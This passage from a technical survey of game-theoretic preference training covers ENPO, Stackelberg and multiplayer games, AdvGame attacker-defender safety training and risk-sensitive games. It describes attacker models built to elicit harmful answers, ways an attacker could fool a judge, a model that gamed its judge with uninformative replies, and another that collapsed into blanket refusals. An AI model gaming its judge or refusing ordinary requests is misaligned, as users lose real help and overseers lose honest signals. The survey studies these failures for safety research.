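In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this can make INPO extremely slow. They construct a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β. With β = 0.01, INPO has at least a 90 percent chance of remaining a constant distance from the equilibrium until it has drawn about 1.8 billion samples. This worst case doesn't show that typical prompts are this hard, but it does mean that an algorithm can converge quickly when win rates are known and still learn very slowly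 from data.

Exploratory Nash preference optimization (ENPO) instead trains a separate explorer policy to find opponents whose strength is uncertain given the existing data.

1. Pair responses from earlier policies with responses from the explorer, and estimate how often each one beats the current policy.
2. Fit the next policy to the mirror descent update based on these estimates. An extra term favors responses that the learner has recently produced, which keeps exploration from destabilizing training.
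3. Choose a new explorer that targets the parts of the game the data cover poorly.

Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β. The proof assumes a finite set of candidate policies that includes the equilibrium and almost all the mirror descent updates, an assumption nobody can verify for a language model. For training, they replace the search for an explorer with a simpler approximation. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this version did better than the reward-based and game-based methods they compared it with, using the same amount of compute.

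## Games with turns and games with many players

The algorithms described so far look for an equilibrium between two players who respond at the same time. One newer proposal lets the second player read the first player's response before writing its own, and another adds more players. Both can keep the payoffs constant-sum. The turn-based game is easier to solve than the original, but a constant sum guarantees much less with three or more players.

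### A leader and a follower

In 1934, the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg analyzed markets in which one company moves first and another reacts. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, apply this idea to preference training. A leader writes a response y. A follower reads the prompt and y, then writes a response y' that should beat it. The follower's policy ω(y' | y) can therefore react differently to each response. The leader's payoff is

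Σ_y π(y) [ Σ_y' ω(y' | y) P(y beats y') + β_F KL( ω(· | y) ‖ ω_ref(· | y) ) ] − β_L KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where β_L and β_F are the two players' penalty strengths and ω_ref is the follower's reference policy. The follower's payoff is 1 minus this expression, which equals its own win rate, minus its own penalty, plus the leader's penalty. The two payoffs always add up to 1, so the game is constant-sum.

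Adding the opponent's penalty to a player's payoff does not change how the player should act in the simultaneous game. In the game with turns, it changes how the leader should act, because some responses force the follower further from its reference policy than others, and the leader gains by choosing them. Pásztor and colleagues' formula for the leader omits the follower's penalty, while Formenti and colleagues include it in a general solution for games of this kind.

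The follower's best reply to a given y is

ω*(y' | y) is proportional to ω_ref(y' | y) exp( P(y' beats y) / β_F ).

This does not depend on how often the leader gives y, so the leader faces a fixed reward for each response:

r(y) = −β_F log Σ_y' ω_ref(y' | y) exp( −P(y beats y') / β_F ).

The leader's best policy π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β_L ), as in reward training. The reward r(y) is close to y's average win rate against the follower's reference policy when β_F is large, and approaches y's win rate against its strongest rival as β_F becomes small. The formula for r(y), known as entropic risk, also appears in the risk-sensitive games.

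Two formulas solve the game, without a fixed-point equation. The solution is unique, and would be even if the payoffs did not sum to a constant, because the follower's problem can be solved separately for each y.

The follower sees the leader's actual response, not just the leader's policy as in the usual Stackelberg setting. This matters because, if the follower knew only the policy, the minimax theorem would make the order of moves irrelevant and the leader would play the Nash mixture.

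### Rock-paper-scissors with turns

In rock-paper-scissors without penalties, the follower answers each move with the one that beats it, so the leader's win rate is zero whatever it plays, compared with 1/2 in the simultaneous game. Mixing equally is still optimal for the leader, but so is every other strategy, including always playing rock.

An uneven cycle shows how the solutions differ. Suppose 45 percent of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, 25 percent rank them B, C, A, and 30 percent rank them C, A, B. Then A beats B with probability 0.75, B beats C with probability 0.70, and C beats A with probability 0.55. The Nash mixture gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.40, 0.10 and 0.50. The Stackelberg leader always gives A, because A's worst defeat is narrower than that of B or C.

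| Policy | Worst-case win rate when the opponent cannot see the response | Win rate when the follower can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Nash mixture | 50% | 35.5% |
| Always A | 45% | 45% |

In voting theory, choosing the candidate with the narrowest worst defeat is called the Simpson-Kramer rule. If one response beats all others, the leader chooses it, just as in the Nash equilibrium. The two solutions therefore differ only when a cycle prevents any response from beating all others, and the leader then falls short of the 50 percent guarantee.

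Pásztor and colleagues see the leader's fixed choice as an advantage where users need consistent answers, but it also brings back the sudden jumps that Munos and colleagues criticized in reward training. In their example of a near-tie between groups of 32, 34 and 34 percent, the leader always gives B. If the first group becomes slightly larger than the other two, the leader switches to A or C.

### Revising an answer for one user

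After training, the follower can revise an answer that a user rejects. Suppose the three rankings are equally common, the leader chooses each response with equal probability, and the user ranks A first, B second and C third. The follower replaces A with C, B with A, and C with B. The probability that the user has seen A is 67 percent after two answers and 100 percent after three, compared with 56 and 70 percent for independent draws from the Nash mixture.

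However, drawing responses at random without repeats would work just as well in this example, because the gain comes from avoiding repeats rather than from beating the previous answer. The method can also fail when one response beats all others. Without penalties, the follower's best reply to that response is to repeat it, so a user in the minority would never see an alternative.

Pásztor and colleagues train a single model for both roles. As the follower, it receives the user's prompt, the first answer and an instruction to improve it. Their algorithm, StackelbergGDA, takes gradient steps for both roles at once, with larger steps for the follower so it can keep up with the leader. Their convergence guarantee covers only the average policy.

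Formenti and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for a version based on mirror descent. With step sizes η_L and η_F, the follower's distance from equilibrium shrinks at a rate of 1 − η_F β_F per step and the leader's at a rate of 1 − η_L β_L, as long as η_L β_L < η_F β_F ≤ 1. The steps can be far larger than in the simultaneous game: for β = 0.008, the earlier condition for penalized mirror descent allows a step size of at most 0.016, while the leader's limit here is almost 125. The policies do not circle because the follower's best reply to each response never changes. Like the theorem for Nash-MD, this one assumes a stored probability for every response, and the follower needs a separate set of probabilities for each response the leader could give.

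### Experiments with the follower

For their main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues built a judge from five reward models trained on human ratings in HelpSteer2. The models score helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with lower complexity and verbosity counting as better. P(y beats y') is the share of the five models that rate y at least as good as y'. Cycles are common because these criteria conflict, and 57 percent of sets of 20 responses contained at least one. Cycles among poor responses also count, so the 57 percent doesn't measure how often a set had no overall winner.

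They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and compared it with Nash-MD and with RLOO, a reward-based method. The last column shows the results when the follower revises the opponent's answer instead of the leader's.

| Opponent | Leader's win rate | Follower's win rate, revising the leader's answer | Follower's win rate, revising the opponent's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 73.4% | 80.0% | 80.3% |
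| RLOO | 61.3% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Nash-MD | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.0% |

The follower also beat the leader in 60.5 percent of comparisons. When the Nash-MD model revised its own answers, the judge preferred the revisions only 49.3 percent of the time, so asking a model to revise is not enough to produce the follower's gain.

But the last two columns are nearly identical. A follower that had learned to exploit a particular answer's weaknesses should do better when it has read the answer it competes against, so these results suggest that the follower mostly learned to write answers the judge likes in general. Part of its lead over the leader also comes from the training loss, which gave the follower five times as much weight as the leader. With equal weights, the leader beat the starting model 76.1 percent of the time and the follower 78.4 percent. With the fivefold weight, the figures were 72.3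 and 80.6 percent.

The advantage over Nash-MD disappeared with larger models. Nash-MD beat the leader in 62 percent of comparisons at 1.5 billion parameters and 64 percent at 3 billion. At both sizes it roughly tied with the follower, which needs two generations per answer. Pásztor and colleagues note that the 3-billion-parameter leader was still improving when training ended.

Another experiment tested repeated sampling for a user who cares about only one of the five attributes. The best of up to five answers from each method was compared with the best of the same number from the starting model. The Stackelberg model's average win rate rose from 73.8 percent with one answer to 76.5 percent with five, while Nash-MD's stayed near 72 percent. RLOO's fell from 59.4 to 33.8 percent because the model had collapsed into repeating a refusal to discuss politics. The Stackelberg model's win rate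 rose from 67.0 to 80.3 percent for correctness but fell from 71.4 to 59.2 percent for low complexity.

The game does not protect against a flawed judge. In one run with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, both roles beat the starting model about 85 percent of the time by answering every prompt with a short, uninformative request for more details.

In a larger test, Pásztor and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that had previously been trained only to imitate example answers. Its length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 8.8 percent to 35.0 percent for the leader and 44.6 percent for the follower. A version trained with DPO scored 33.4 percent. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, the leader improved from 67.5 to 71.7 percent, but the follower scored only 61.9 percent. The follower's longer prompt may explain its lower score,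 because the model also did worse in that role before this training. The test did not include a Nash method, so it cannot show whether taking turns caused the gains.

### Using turns to find a judge's mistakes

Formenti and colleagues use a leader and a follower to find comparisons on which a preference model is probably wrong, so that people can label them. They train five preference models on separate sets of prompts, and the payoff is the variance of the five predicted probabilities that y beats y'. The leader looks for a response on which the models agree whatever the alternative, and the follower looks for an alternative that makes them disagree. The payoff therefore measures uncertainty about the judge, whose probabilities the original Stackelberg game assumes are correct.

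The follower receives the variance and the leader its negative, so the game is zero-sum. It is not symmetric, because the players want opposite things from the same comparison, so a single policy playing against a copy of itself would not solve it. Using the variance as the payoff also keeps the follower from winning by copying the leader's response. Every model gives identical responses a probability of 1/2, so the variance of a copied pair is zero, whereas a payoff that was highest when the average prediction was close to 1/2 would reward copying.

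Training two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B in this game raised the average variance from 0.005 to 0.014. Formenti and colleagues flagged comparisons whose variance would have put them in the top 10 percent before training. After training, 33.7 percent of the pair's comparisons met this threshold. The language model that stood in for people gave 11 verdicts per comparison. Flagged errors made up 9.6 percent of all comparisons from the trained pair and 4.4 percent from the untrained pair.

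The benefit for human labeling is less clear. Errors of all kinds fell from 34.3 percent of comparisons before training to 19.4 percent after. After training, 29.7 percent of flagged comparisons were errors. For the untrained pair, the share was probably around 44 percent, since about a tenth of its comparisons were flagged. If human labels cost much more than generating text, it may be cheaper to generate many comparisons with the untrained models and label the flagged ones. Formenti and colleagues did not test whether correcting the errors improves the preference models.

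The leader also wrote reasonably good answers. It won 54.9 percent of comparisons against a Nash-MD policy and 50.7 percent against a Stackelberg leader trained on preferences. All three were trained on the same 2,000 prompts, but the disagreement game used many more responses per prompt and 500 training steps, compared with 63 steps for the other two methods.

### Payoffs against a group

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the game to n players. They argue that training against one opponent gives too narrow a picture of the varied people and criteria that a model has to satisfy. Player i's payoff in their method, MNPO, is

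P(y_i beats the group of all other responses) − β KL(π_i ‖ π_ref),

averaged over responses drawn from all n policies. To define a win against a group, they use the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two responses:

P(y_i beats the group) = exp r(y_i) / Σ_j exp r(y_j).

The sum in the denominator includes y_i. These probabilities sum to 1 over all players, so the payoffs add up to 1 − β Σ_i KL(π_i ‖ π_ref). As in the two-player game, we can add the opponents' KL penalties to each player's payoff, here multiplying the penalties by β/(n − 1). The payoffs then sum to exactly 1, and no best reply changes. MNPO's game with a shared Plackett-Luce judge is therefore strategically equivalent to a constant-sum game.

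Other definitions of a group win can break this property. Suppose a player wins only if its response beats every other response in a direct comparison. If three players show rock, paper and scissors, nobody wins, and the win probabilities add up to zero.

MNPO's update rule uses a different payoff, the average of pairwise win rates:

(1/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} P(π_i beats π_j).

There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of players, and each pair contributes 1/(n − 1) to the total. The payoffs therefore add up to n/2, which is again constant.

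The game is no longer constant-sum if each player has its own judge, as in a variant called HT-MNPO. Suppose the first player's judge always prefers the longer response and the second player's judge always prefers the shorter one. If the first player writes a long response and the second a short one, both win, and their payoffs add up to 2. If both write the same response, their payoffs add up to 1. Wu, Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this game is general-sum and that their convergence guarantee does not cover it.

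### What a constant sum guarantees with three players

Any two-player game can be turned into a constant-sum game by adding a third player who makes no choices and receives whatever keeps the total constant. In the earlier example of two companies choosing a file format, this player would get −3 when the companies agree and 0 when they do not. The payoffs then always add up to zero, but agreeing on X and agreeing on Y are still both equilibria, and each company still prefers a different one. Constant-sum games with three players can therefore have all the difficulties of general-sum games.

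An equilibrium strategy also no longer protects a player from its opponents. In a two-player zero-sum game, an opponent can lower a player's payoff only by raising its own, which it can't do by deviating from an equilibrium. With three players, an opponent can lower a player's payoff without raising its own, because the third player can gain instead. If both companies use X and the second switches to Y, the first company's payoff falls from 2 to 0 and the second's from 1 to 0, while the third player gains 3.

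Much of the protection returns if each player's payoff is an average over pairwise contests, as in MNPO's update rule. Game theorists call this a polymatrix game. An equilibrium policy π* of the two-player game without penalties wins at least half the time against each opponent, so its average is at least 1/2 even if the others cooperate against it. Since every player can secure 1/2 and the n players' payoffs add up to n/2, each player receives exactly 1/2 in every equilibrium.

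Learning also works again. Suppose every player keeps its regret low over T rounds.

1. In a pairwise game, a fixed policy's average payoff over the rounds equals its payoff against the opponents' average policies.
2. Because regret is low, no fixed policy would have earned a player much more than it actually earned.
3. The players' actual payoffs add up to n/2 in every round, and so do the payoffs of their average policies.
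4. The players' possible gains from leaving their average policies therefore add up to at most their total average regret. No gain is negative, so each one must be small.

The average policies therefore approach an equilibrium. The first step fails for a payoff against a group, because the result depends on which responses appear together in a round.

### A game that rewards different answers

The pairwise structure that restores these guarantees also makes the extra players redundant. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, point out that the two-player Nash policy π* is also an equilibrium of the game with averaged win rates, because if everyone else plays π*, no policy can win more than half the time, and π* wins exactly half.

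They propose a different game with k + 1 players, in which a player wins only if a user prefers its response to all k others. In a symmetric equilibrium, all players use the same policy, so each wins with probability at most 1/(k + 1), and none can gain by switching policies. Therefore, if a user compares k independent samples from the equilibrium policy with one response from any other policy, then with probability at least k/(k + 1) the user finds at least one of the samples as good as that response. No method can guarantee more in general. The proof relies on symmetry and the fact that at most one player can win, but it doesn't need the minimax theorem.

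For example, suppose 60 percent of users prefer A and 40 percent prefer B. The two-player Nash policy always gives A, so drawing more samples never helps the users who prefer B. In the three-player game, where a duplicate does not count as a win, the equilibrium policy gives A about 55 percent of the time. After two samples, 80 percent of those who prefer A and 70 percent of those who prefer B have seen their favorite.

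This game changes the solution in a useful way, but it is harder to solve. Cai and Zheng note that self-play with more than two players has no general convergence guarantee, and that the game can also have equilibria in which the players use different policies.

### What MNPO adds in practice

In the main version of MNPO, the opponents are earlier versions of the same policy. The current policy generates both responses in each training pair, and a judge picks the better one. The earlier policies enter the loss only as weighted reference points for the new policy's log-odds. Counting players this way, Wu, Huang and colleagues describe DPO as a two-player method and INPO as a three-player method. The experiments therefore mainly test whether several reference points work better than one or two.

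Gemma-2-9B was trained for three rounds on prompts from UltraFeedback, and GPT-5-mini judged the results. MT-Bench is a set of conversations scored out of 10.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.2% | 45.0% | 6.49 |
| DPO | 54.4% | 45.6% | 6.87 |
| SPPO | 56.0% | 43.9% | 6.86 |
| INPO | 56.1% | 48.0% | 6.95 |
| MNPO, past policies | 57.3% | 52.3% | 7.03 |
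| HT-MNPO, ArmoRM judge | 57.6% | 50.9% | 7.52 |
| HT-MNPO, Skywork judge | 56.0% | 50.3% | 7.40 |
| HT-MNPO, Athene judge | 59.6% | 51.2% | 7.07 |

MNPO with past policies beat every earlier method on all three benchmarks. Its lead over INPO on AlpacaEval was only 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance with 805 prompts, but its lead on Arena-Hard was larger. Across seven tests of instruction following, knowledge and common sense, it averaged 71.1 percent, compared with 70.3 percent for both INPO and the starting model. Almost all of that difference came from the science questions in one test, GPQA.

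These comparisons do not isolate the effect of many opponents. All methods started from the same model, and INPO is the closest match because it also trains in rounds. But Wu, Huang and colleagues ran INPO with the settings from its original paper, while for their own method they searched over six weights for each of two past policies and five values of another setting. A fair test would tune a version with a single past policy just as carefully, but the benchmark results include no such version. HT-MNPO also learns from two additional reward models, so its gains could come from the extra feedback.

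The judge in the main version, ArmoRM, gives each response a single score, so its preferences cannot form cycles. The results therefore provide no evidence that more players help when preferences are cyclic.

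## A general-sum game between an attacking and a defending model

In the preference game, both players are rewarded for writing the response that the judge prefers. AdvGame, the method in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), instead trains two models together on different tasks. An attacker writes prompts meant to make a defender misbehave, and the defender answers them. Developers can then deploy the defender and use the attacker to test other models. The game is general-sum because the attacker's reward is not simply the negative of the defender's.

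### The two roles

Each round starts from a seed s, a request whose class c is either harmful or benign. The attacker ρ rewrites the seed as a prompt x with the same meaning. The defender π sees only x and writes a response y. The attacker maximizes

(average of R_att(c, s, x, y)) − β KL(ρ ‖ ρ_ref),

and the defender maximizes

(average of R_def(c, s, x, y)) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The rewards depend on the response's compliance, which is how directly it answers the request, and its deflection, which is how well it steers the user toward safe, related information instead. A plain refusal counts as a weak deflection.

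| Request | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | deflection | compliance |
| Benign | compliance | deflection |

The benign requests keep the defender from refusing everything. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that refusing every request is optimal for the defender in a purely opposed game where all requests are harmful and refusing is always safe. Benign requests can prevent this outcome without a general-sum game. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, also include them in Self-RedTeam, an earlier method in which one model plays both roles for opposed rewards.

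### What an opposed attacker would learn

Paulus and colleagues object to opposed rewards because they would reward the attacker for eliciting gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a compliant answer. Suppose the request is harmful, and deflection and compliance are each scored 0 or 1. The defender would earn 0 for gibberish, and the attacker, whose reward is 1 minus the defender's, would earn 1.

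| Defender's response | Defender | Opposed attacker | AdvGame attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful deflection | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful answer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two attackers' rewards differ only for gibberish. There the AdvGame payoffs add up to 0 instead of 1, which makes the game general-sum.

This difference can change what the attacker learns. Suppose a misleading prompt gets a harmful answer 30 percent of the time, a confusing prompt gets gibberish 60 percent of the time, and the defender otherwise deflects. The opposed attacker gets an average reward of 0.3 from misleading prompts and 0.6 from confusing ones, so it learns to write confusing prompts. The defender then learns to stay coherent but gets little practice at recognizing harmful requests. The AdvGame attacker also gets 0.3 from misleading prompts but nothing from confusing ones, so it learns to write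 misleading prompts.

The attacker could still exploit the judge by changing the subject. Because the judge compares the response with the original seed, a helpful answer to a different question would look like a deflection. A separate faithfulness check prevents this by making any prompt that changes the seed's meaning lose to one that preserves it.

The defender's reward is the same with either attacker, so the choice of attacker changes which prompts the defender trains on but not the best answer to a given prompt. The case for a general-sum game is therefore mainly about training. Paulus and colleagues did not train an attacker on negated rewards with everything else unchanged, so they did not test this case directly.

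Whether an attacker whose reward is the opposite of the defender's would try to elicit gibberish also depends on the score used to set their rewards. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) scores how fully a response carries out a harmful request. The attacker earns this score and the defender earns 1 minus it. A gibberish response therefore earns the attacker almost nothing, but the defender could earn nearly full reward by answering harmful requests with gibberish.

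*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues that opposed rewards stabilize training and keep both players from improving at once. In AdvGame, though, both can improve if the defender writes less gibberish, which is desirable. Separate objectives have a precedent in work on classifiers. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) found that the usual approximation of the zero-sum game removes the game's robustness guarantees.

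### Comparisons in place of scores

AdvGame's main version never computes R_att or R_def. A judge compares two outputs from the same player, and the Bradley-Terry model links its choices to the rewards:

P_def(y beats y') = σ( R_def(y) − R_def(y') ).

For the defender, the judge compares two responses, y and y', to the same prompt. For the attacker, it compares two prompts by the responses they produced. So, unlike in the preference game, a player's payoff is not its win rate against the other player. Training uses the DPO loss.

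A second version, based on IPO, does not need the Bradley-Terry assumption. Each role plays a constant-sum preference game against a rival version of itself, while the game between attacker and defender remains general-sum.

Paulus and colleagues prefer comparisons because safety scores have no ground truth and may mean different things for different prompts, which a policy can exploit. Their judge still scores each response from 0 to 10, but it reads the two responses side by side. When the judge scored responses separately, training rewards looked higher, but the defender did worse on safety and usefulness benchmarks.

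### The training loop

Each training step works as follows.

1. The attacker writes two prompts for each harmful or benign seed.
2. The judge checks whether each prompt preserves the seed's meaning.
3. The defender writes two responses to each faithful prompt, and the judge picks the better one.
4. The judge compares the two prompts by the better response to each, using the attacker's criterion. If only one prompt is faithful, it wins. If neither is, training skips the seed.
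5. Both models take a gradient step on their own winners and losers.

Using the better response in step 4 trains the attacker against a slightly improved defender, an idea borrowed from optimistic algorithms such as ONPO.

The models that write the prompts and responses use running averages of the trained models' parameters. This averaging substitutes for the mixture in Nash-MD. Without it, the share of harmful responses rose from 4.7 to 19.9 percent on HarmBench and from 8.5 to 49.5 percent on WildJailbreak, two collections of adversarial prompts.

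### Safety and usefulness

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last column uses GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that learns from scores. The benign requests in WildJailbreak resemble attacks, while those in XSTest only sound unsafe.

| Measure | Original model | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame, DPO | AdvGame, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 14.9% |
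| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Benign requests answered, WildJailbreak | 100.0% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
| Benign requests answered, XSTest | 82.4% | 82.8% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| Arena-Hard | 55.5% | 52.2% | 61.3% | 51.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 29.9% | 28.6% | 27.6% | 25.4% |

AdvGame with DPO made the model much safer and only slightly less useful. The model also resisted two automated attack methods that adapt to the defender. These methods succeeded 45.0 and 48.8 percent of the time against the original model, 37.2 and 40.3 percent against Self-RedTeam, and 7.2 and 10.0 percent against AdvGame. A third method, which produces unreadable text, succeeded 25.3 percent of the time against AdvGame and 23.4 percent against Self-RedTeam. Paulus and colleagues designed AdvGame only for attacks in natural language.

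Llama-3.1-8B had a larger drop in the share of benign WildJailbreak requests it answered, from 98.8 to 69.9 percent, while its harmful responses fell from 58.6 to 6.4 percent. Paulus and colleagues attribute the larger drop to a weaker attacker that produced too few difficult benign prompts. Another defense, LifelongSA, was far more restrictive. It gave harmful responses to 0.1 percent of WildJailbreak's harmful prompts but answered 11.2 percent of its benign ones.

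These results don't show that general-sum rewards caused the improvement, because AdvGame also differs from Self-RedTeam in using separate models, comparisons and running averages. The GRPO version keeps the general-sum rewards and separate models, yet it barely beats Self-RedTeam on HarmBench. Without running averages, even the DPO version gives more harmful responses than Self-RedTeam on both HarmBench and WildJailbreak.

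Researchers also disagree about whether score-based training is stable. Paulus and colleagues saw large fluctuations with GRPO, though they say better settings might help. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained stably with GRPO, starting with an attacker they had already trained on its own. Their best defender gave harmful responses to 4.7 percent of HarmBench prompts. But the two papers' figures can't be compared directly, because the same original model scores 18.8 percent in one and 31.6 percent in the other.

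### What is lost without a constant sum

In a two-player constant-sum game, a player gets the minimax value in every equilibrium, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that value against any opponent. In a general-sum game, whether it arises from different aims or from risk aversion, a player's equilibrium payoff can differ from what the equilibrium strategy guarantees.

The earlier example of two companies choosing a file format shows this. It has three equilibria: both companies use X, both use Y, or each uses its preferred format with probability 2/3. The first company's expected payoffs in these equilibria are 2, 1 and 2/3, respectively. If it always uses X, as in the first equilibrium, it gets nothing if the second company uses Y. It can guarantee itself an expected payoff of 2/3 by using X with probability 1/3, but it doesn't use that strategy in any of the equilibria.

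Strategies from different equilibria also may not form an equilibrium when combined. If the first company uses X from one equilibrium and the second uses Y from another, both earn nothing. In a two-player constant-sum game, such a combination would be an equilibrium.

In a general-sum game, a KL penalty no longer ensures a single equilibrium. Suppose two players each earn 1 if they choose the same one of two options and 0 otherwise, and the reference policy gives both options equal probability. If the other player chooses the first option with probability q, the best reply has log-odds of (2q − 1)/β for that option. When β is at least 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each option half the time. When β = 1/4, there are two more equilibria, one for each option, in which each player chooses that option about 98 percent of the time. After subtracting the penalty, each player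 earns 0.81 in these two equilibria and 0.5 when both choose each option half the time.

Where training ends can then depend on where it starts. If both players initially choose the first option 60 percent of the time, small steps toward their best replies lead to the equilibrium that favors that option. If they start at 40 percent, they end up favoring the second. Unlike the win rates in the preference game, the payoffs here do not sum to a constant, so only a strong enough penalty ensures a single equilibrium. The convergence proofs for Nash-MD, EGPO and COMAL and the low-regret argument for self-play also depend on the constant sum.

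### What the order of moves provides instead

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame still has a unique equilibrium in an idealized version where the defender is given the seed and its class and can set the probability of each response separately. The defender's best policy then has the same form as in penalized reward training, with R_def as the reward, and does not depend on how often the attacker uses each prompt. Each prompt therefore has a fixed average reward for the attacker, which moves first, so the attacker also has only one best policy, as the first player does in the Stackelberg game.

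The real defender sees only the prompt. If the same prompt can come from a harmful or a benign seed, the best answer depends on how often each occurs, and therefore on the attacker. The two problems are no longer separate, so the uniqueness argument fails. Paulus and colleagues also do not prove that training converges.

However, a safety guarantee can hold without opposed rewards. Liu, Jiang and colleagues prove that the defender is safe in any equilibrium of the idealized opposed game. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would always use it, and the defender would do better by refusing. The proof requires that the attacker gain from unsafe answers.

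*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to answer every possible prompt optimally, including prompts the attacker never uses. If unsafe answers receive a reward below zero and a refusal receives at least zero, an unsafe answer is never optimal. Wen and colleagues train with mostly opposed rewards, but their proof does not depend on the attacker's reward, so it also covers general-sum games.

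With a KL penalty, the guarantee becomes approximate. If a safe answer earns 1 more than an unsafe one and β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of giving the unsafe answer rather than the safe one are about 22,000 times lower than the reference policy's, but not zero. The guarantee also doesn't ensure usefulness, since a defender that refuses everything is safe too. La Malfa and colleagues therefore propose finding the most helpful defender among those that never produce a harmful outcome.

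In practice, training can stay far from any equilibrium. *DACE* (2026) describes attackers that settle on a few successful strategies and defenders that forget how to handle earlier attacks. It addresses these problems by rewarding varied attacks and replaying old ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues also saw their attackers' strategies become less varied, which they suggest may explain their defender's weakness against unfamiliar attacks. In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI researchers train the attacker against a diverse group of defenders that learn at the same time.

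## Risk-sensitive preference games: replacing the average win rate

AdvGame gives its two players different aims. A game whose players have the same aim can also be general-sum if that aim involves more than the average win rate. In May 2026, Horwitz and colleagues proposed risk-sensitive preference games, in which a player gives extra weight to the opposing responses it does badly against.

Suppose the opponent gives one of two responses with equal probability. A steady response beats each with probability 0.6. An uneven response always beats the first but beats the second with probability only 0.2. The steady and uneven responses both have an average win rate of 0.6, so the original game treats them as equally good against this opponent, but a risk-averse player prefers the steady one. Horwitz and colleagues argue that averages can hide serious failures, such as chatbots that reinforce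 the delusions of vulnerable users while scoring well on standard benchmarks.

### Risk-adjusted values

A risk-adjusted value R(X) summarizes an uncertain payoff X in a single number. It has three properties.

- It is increasing: if X is no higher than Y in any outcome, then R(X) ≤ R(Y).
- It is concave: R(λX + (1 − λ)Y) ≥ λR(X) + (1 − λ)R(Y) for any λ between 0 and 1.
- It rises by c when the payoff rises by c: R(X + c) = R(X) + c for any constant c.

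Concavity means that hedging between two random payoffs is worth at least as much as the average of their separate values. Suppose X is 1 if a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, and Y is 1 if it lands tails and 0 otherwise. Then (X + Y)/2 is always 1/2, and R(1/2) must be at least (R(X) + R(Y))/2.

Many authors instead define a measure of risk, which players minimize. *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion* (Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi, 2024) uses a measure that is decreasing and convex, and that falls by c when the payoff rises by c. The formal definition in Horwitz and colleagues' paper mixes the two conventions by requiring both R(1) ≤ R(0) and R(1) = R(0) + 1, which is impossible. Their proofs use the version given above.

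They mainly work with two measures. The first is entropic risk,

Ent_τ(X) = −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τX)],

where E stands for the average. The exponential gives low payoffs more weight, and a larger τ strengthens this effect. As τ approaches zero, the value approaches the ordinary average. As τ grows, it approaches the worst possible payoff. For small τ, it is roughly the average minus τ/2 times the variance.

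The second measure is conditional value at risk, CVaR_α, the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary average.

For a fair coin that pays 1 or 0, entropic risk with τ = 1 gives −log((1 + exp(−1))/2), or about 0.38. With α = 0.75, the worst 75% of outcomes are all the tails and half of the heads, so CVaR is 0.25/0.75, or about 0.33. For any α up to 1/2, the worst outcomes are all tails, so CVaR is zero. The table also shows the values of the steady and uneven responses.

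| Payoff | Average | Entropic, τ = 1 | Entropic, τ = 10 | CVaR, α = 0.75 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin (1 or 0) | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| Steady response (0.6 or 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uneven response (1 or 0.2) | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.20 |

Both measures can also be read as worst cases. Imagine an adversary who changes the probabilities of the opponent's responses to lower the player's average payoff. Under entropic risk, the adversary pays a penalty of 1/τ times the KL divergence from the original probabilities:

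Ent_τ(X) = min_q { E_q[X] + (1/τ) KL(q ‖ p) },

where p is the original distribution and q the adversary's. For the uneven response, an adversary with τ = 1 raises the probability of the stronger opposing response from 50 to 69 percent. With τ = 10, it raises the probability to over 99.9 percent. Under CVaR, the adversary pays no penalty but can multiply each probability by at most 1/α.

In the Stackelberg game, the follower is a real adversary of this kind. The leader's reward for a response is that response's entropic risk with τ = 1/β_F, with opposing responses drawn from the follower's reference policy. In a risk-sensitive preference game, the adversary is imaginary and starts from the other player's current policy instead.

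### The payoff and the fixed point

Horwitz and colleagues replace each response's average win rate with its risk-adjusted win rate over the opponent's draws. The payoff of policy π against π' becomes

Σ_y π(y) R_{y'∼π'}[ P(y beats y') ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π' ‖ π_ref).

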